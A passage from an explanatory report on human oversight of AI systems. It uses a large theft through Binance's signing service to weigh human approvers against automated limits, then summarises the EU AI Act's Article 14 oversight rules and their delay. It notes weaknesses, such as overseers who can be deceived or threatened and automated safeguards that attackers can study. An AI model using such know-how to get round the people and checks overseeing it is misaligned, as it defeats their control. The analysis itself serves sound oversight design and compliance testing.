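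Binance had followed this advice, and its signing service approved more than $6 billion of theft. A human approver might have helped stop one part of the attack, the authorisation that let the attackers take about $3.35 billion, or 53% of the total. An approver who saw only such unusual requests would have had very little work and good reason to question each one.

That share is an upper limit, because the attackers might have taken some of the money even without the authorisation. Donnelly calculates that emptying the main wallet that way would have taken 64 separate signatures. Each was a chance for somebody to notice, but the attackers might have obtained many of them before anyone did. The other 47% of the money left in transfers that resembled ordinary payments. A person reviewing those among thousands of real withdrawals would probably have approved them, but an automatic limit on the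 total withdrawn in any ten minutes could have stopped most of them.

The argument against routine approval seems right for routine payments but doesn't extend to changes of control. When a company removes approvers, it has to move the limits and rules they applied into the signing service, where a request can't bypass them. Most of the changes Binance lists are of this sort, including stronger risk controls on the wallet service, stricter device controls and AI that looks for unusual behaviour, which is another automated safeguard that attackers can study.

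Level 4 is a more radical way to do without approvers because it removes the power itself, leaving attackers nothing to capture. If a company removes only the approver, whoever controls the machine has the power. A company could instead arrange with its bank that the agent's account can pay only existing suppliers, so that no approval, genuine or forged, would send money anywhere else. It would then need another route for paying new suppliers, and would have to protect that route as well.

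### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and medicine. The current wording of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

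Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

These requirements cover much of what the experiments found lacking. They apply to foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, but none specifically addresses an attacker who deceives or threatens the overseer. A company could meet all of them with a single overseer, one display and no delay.

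Article 14 requires more than one person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate, it doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

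Article 14 comes closest to requiring independence with the word "separately". If each of the two people wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 1% of them. If a misleading image also fools both together 5% of the time, they will confirm about 6%. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. They may therefore have the same employer, look at the same screen and both want to finish.

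These rules do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that are already subject to safety law. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that will check compliance.

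The delay leaves time to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes options from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that two people signed, but would have to plant false matches to find out whether those two would catch them. Testing whether they would withstand an attack would also require a red team, a group hired to behave like real attackers, with permission to target the overseers as well as the software.
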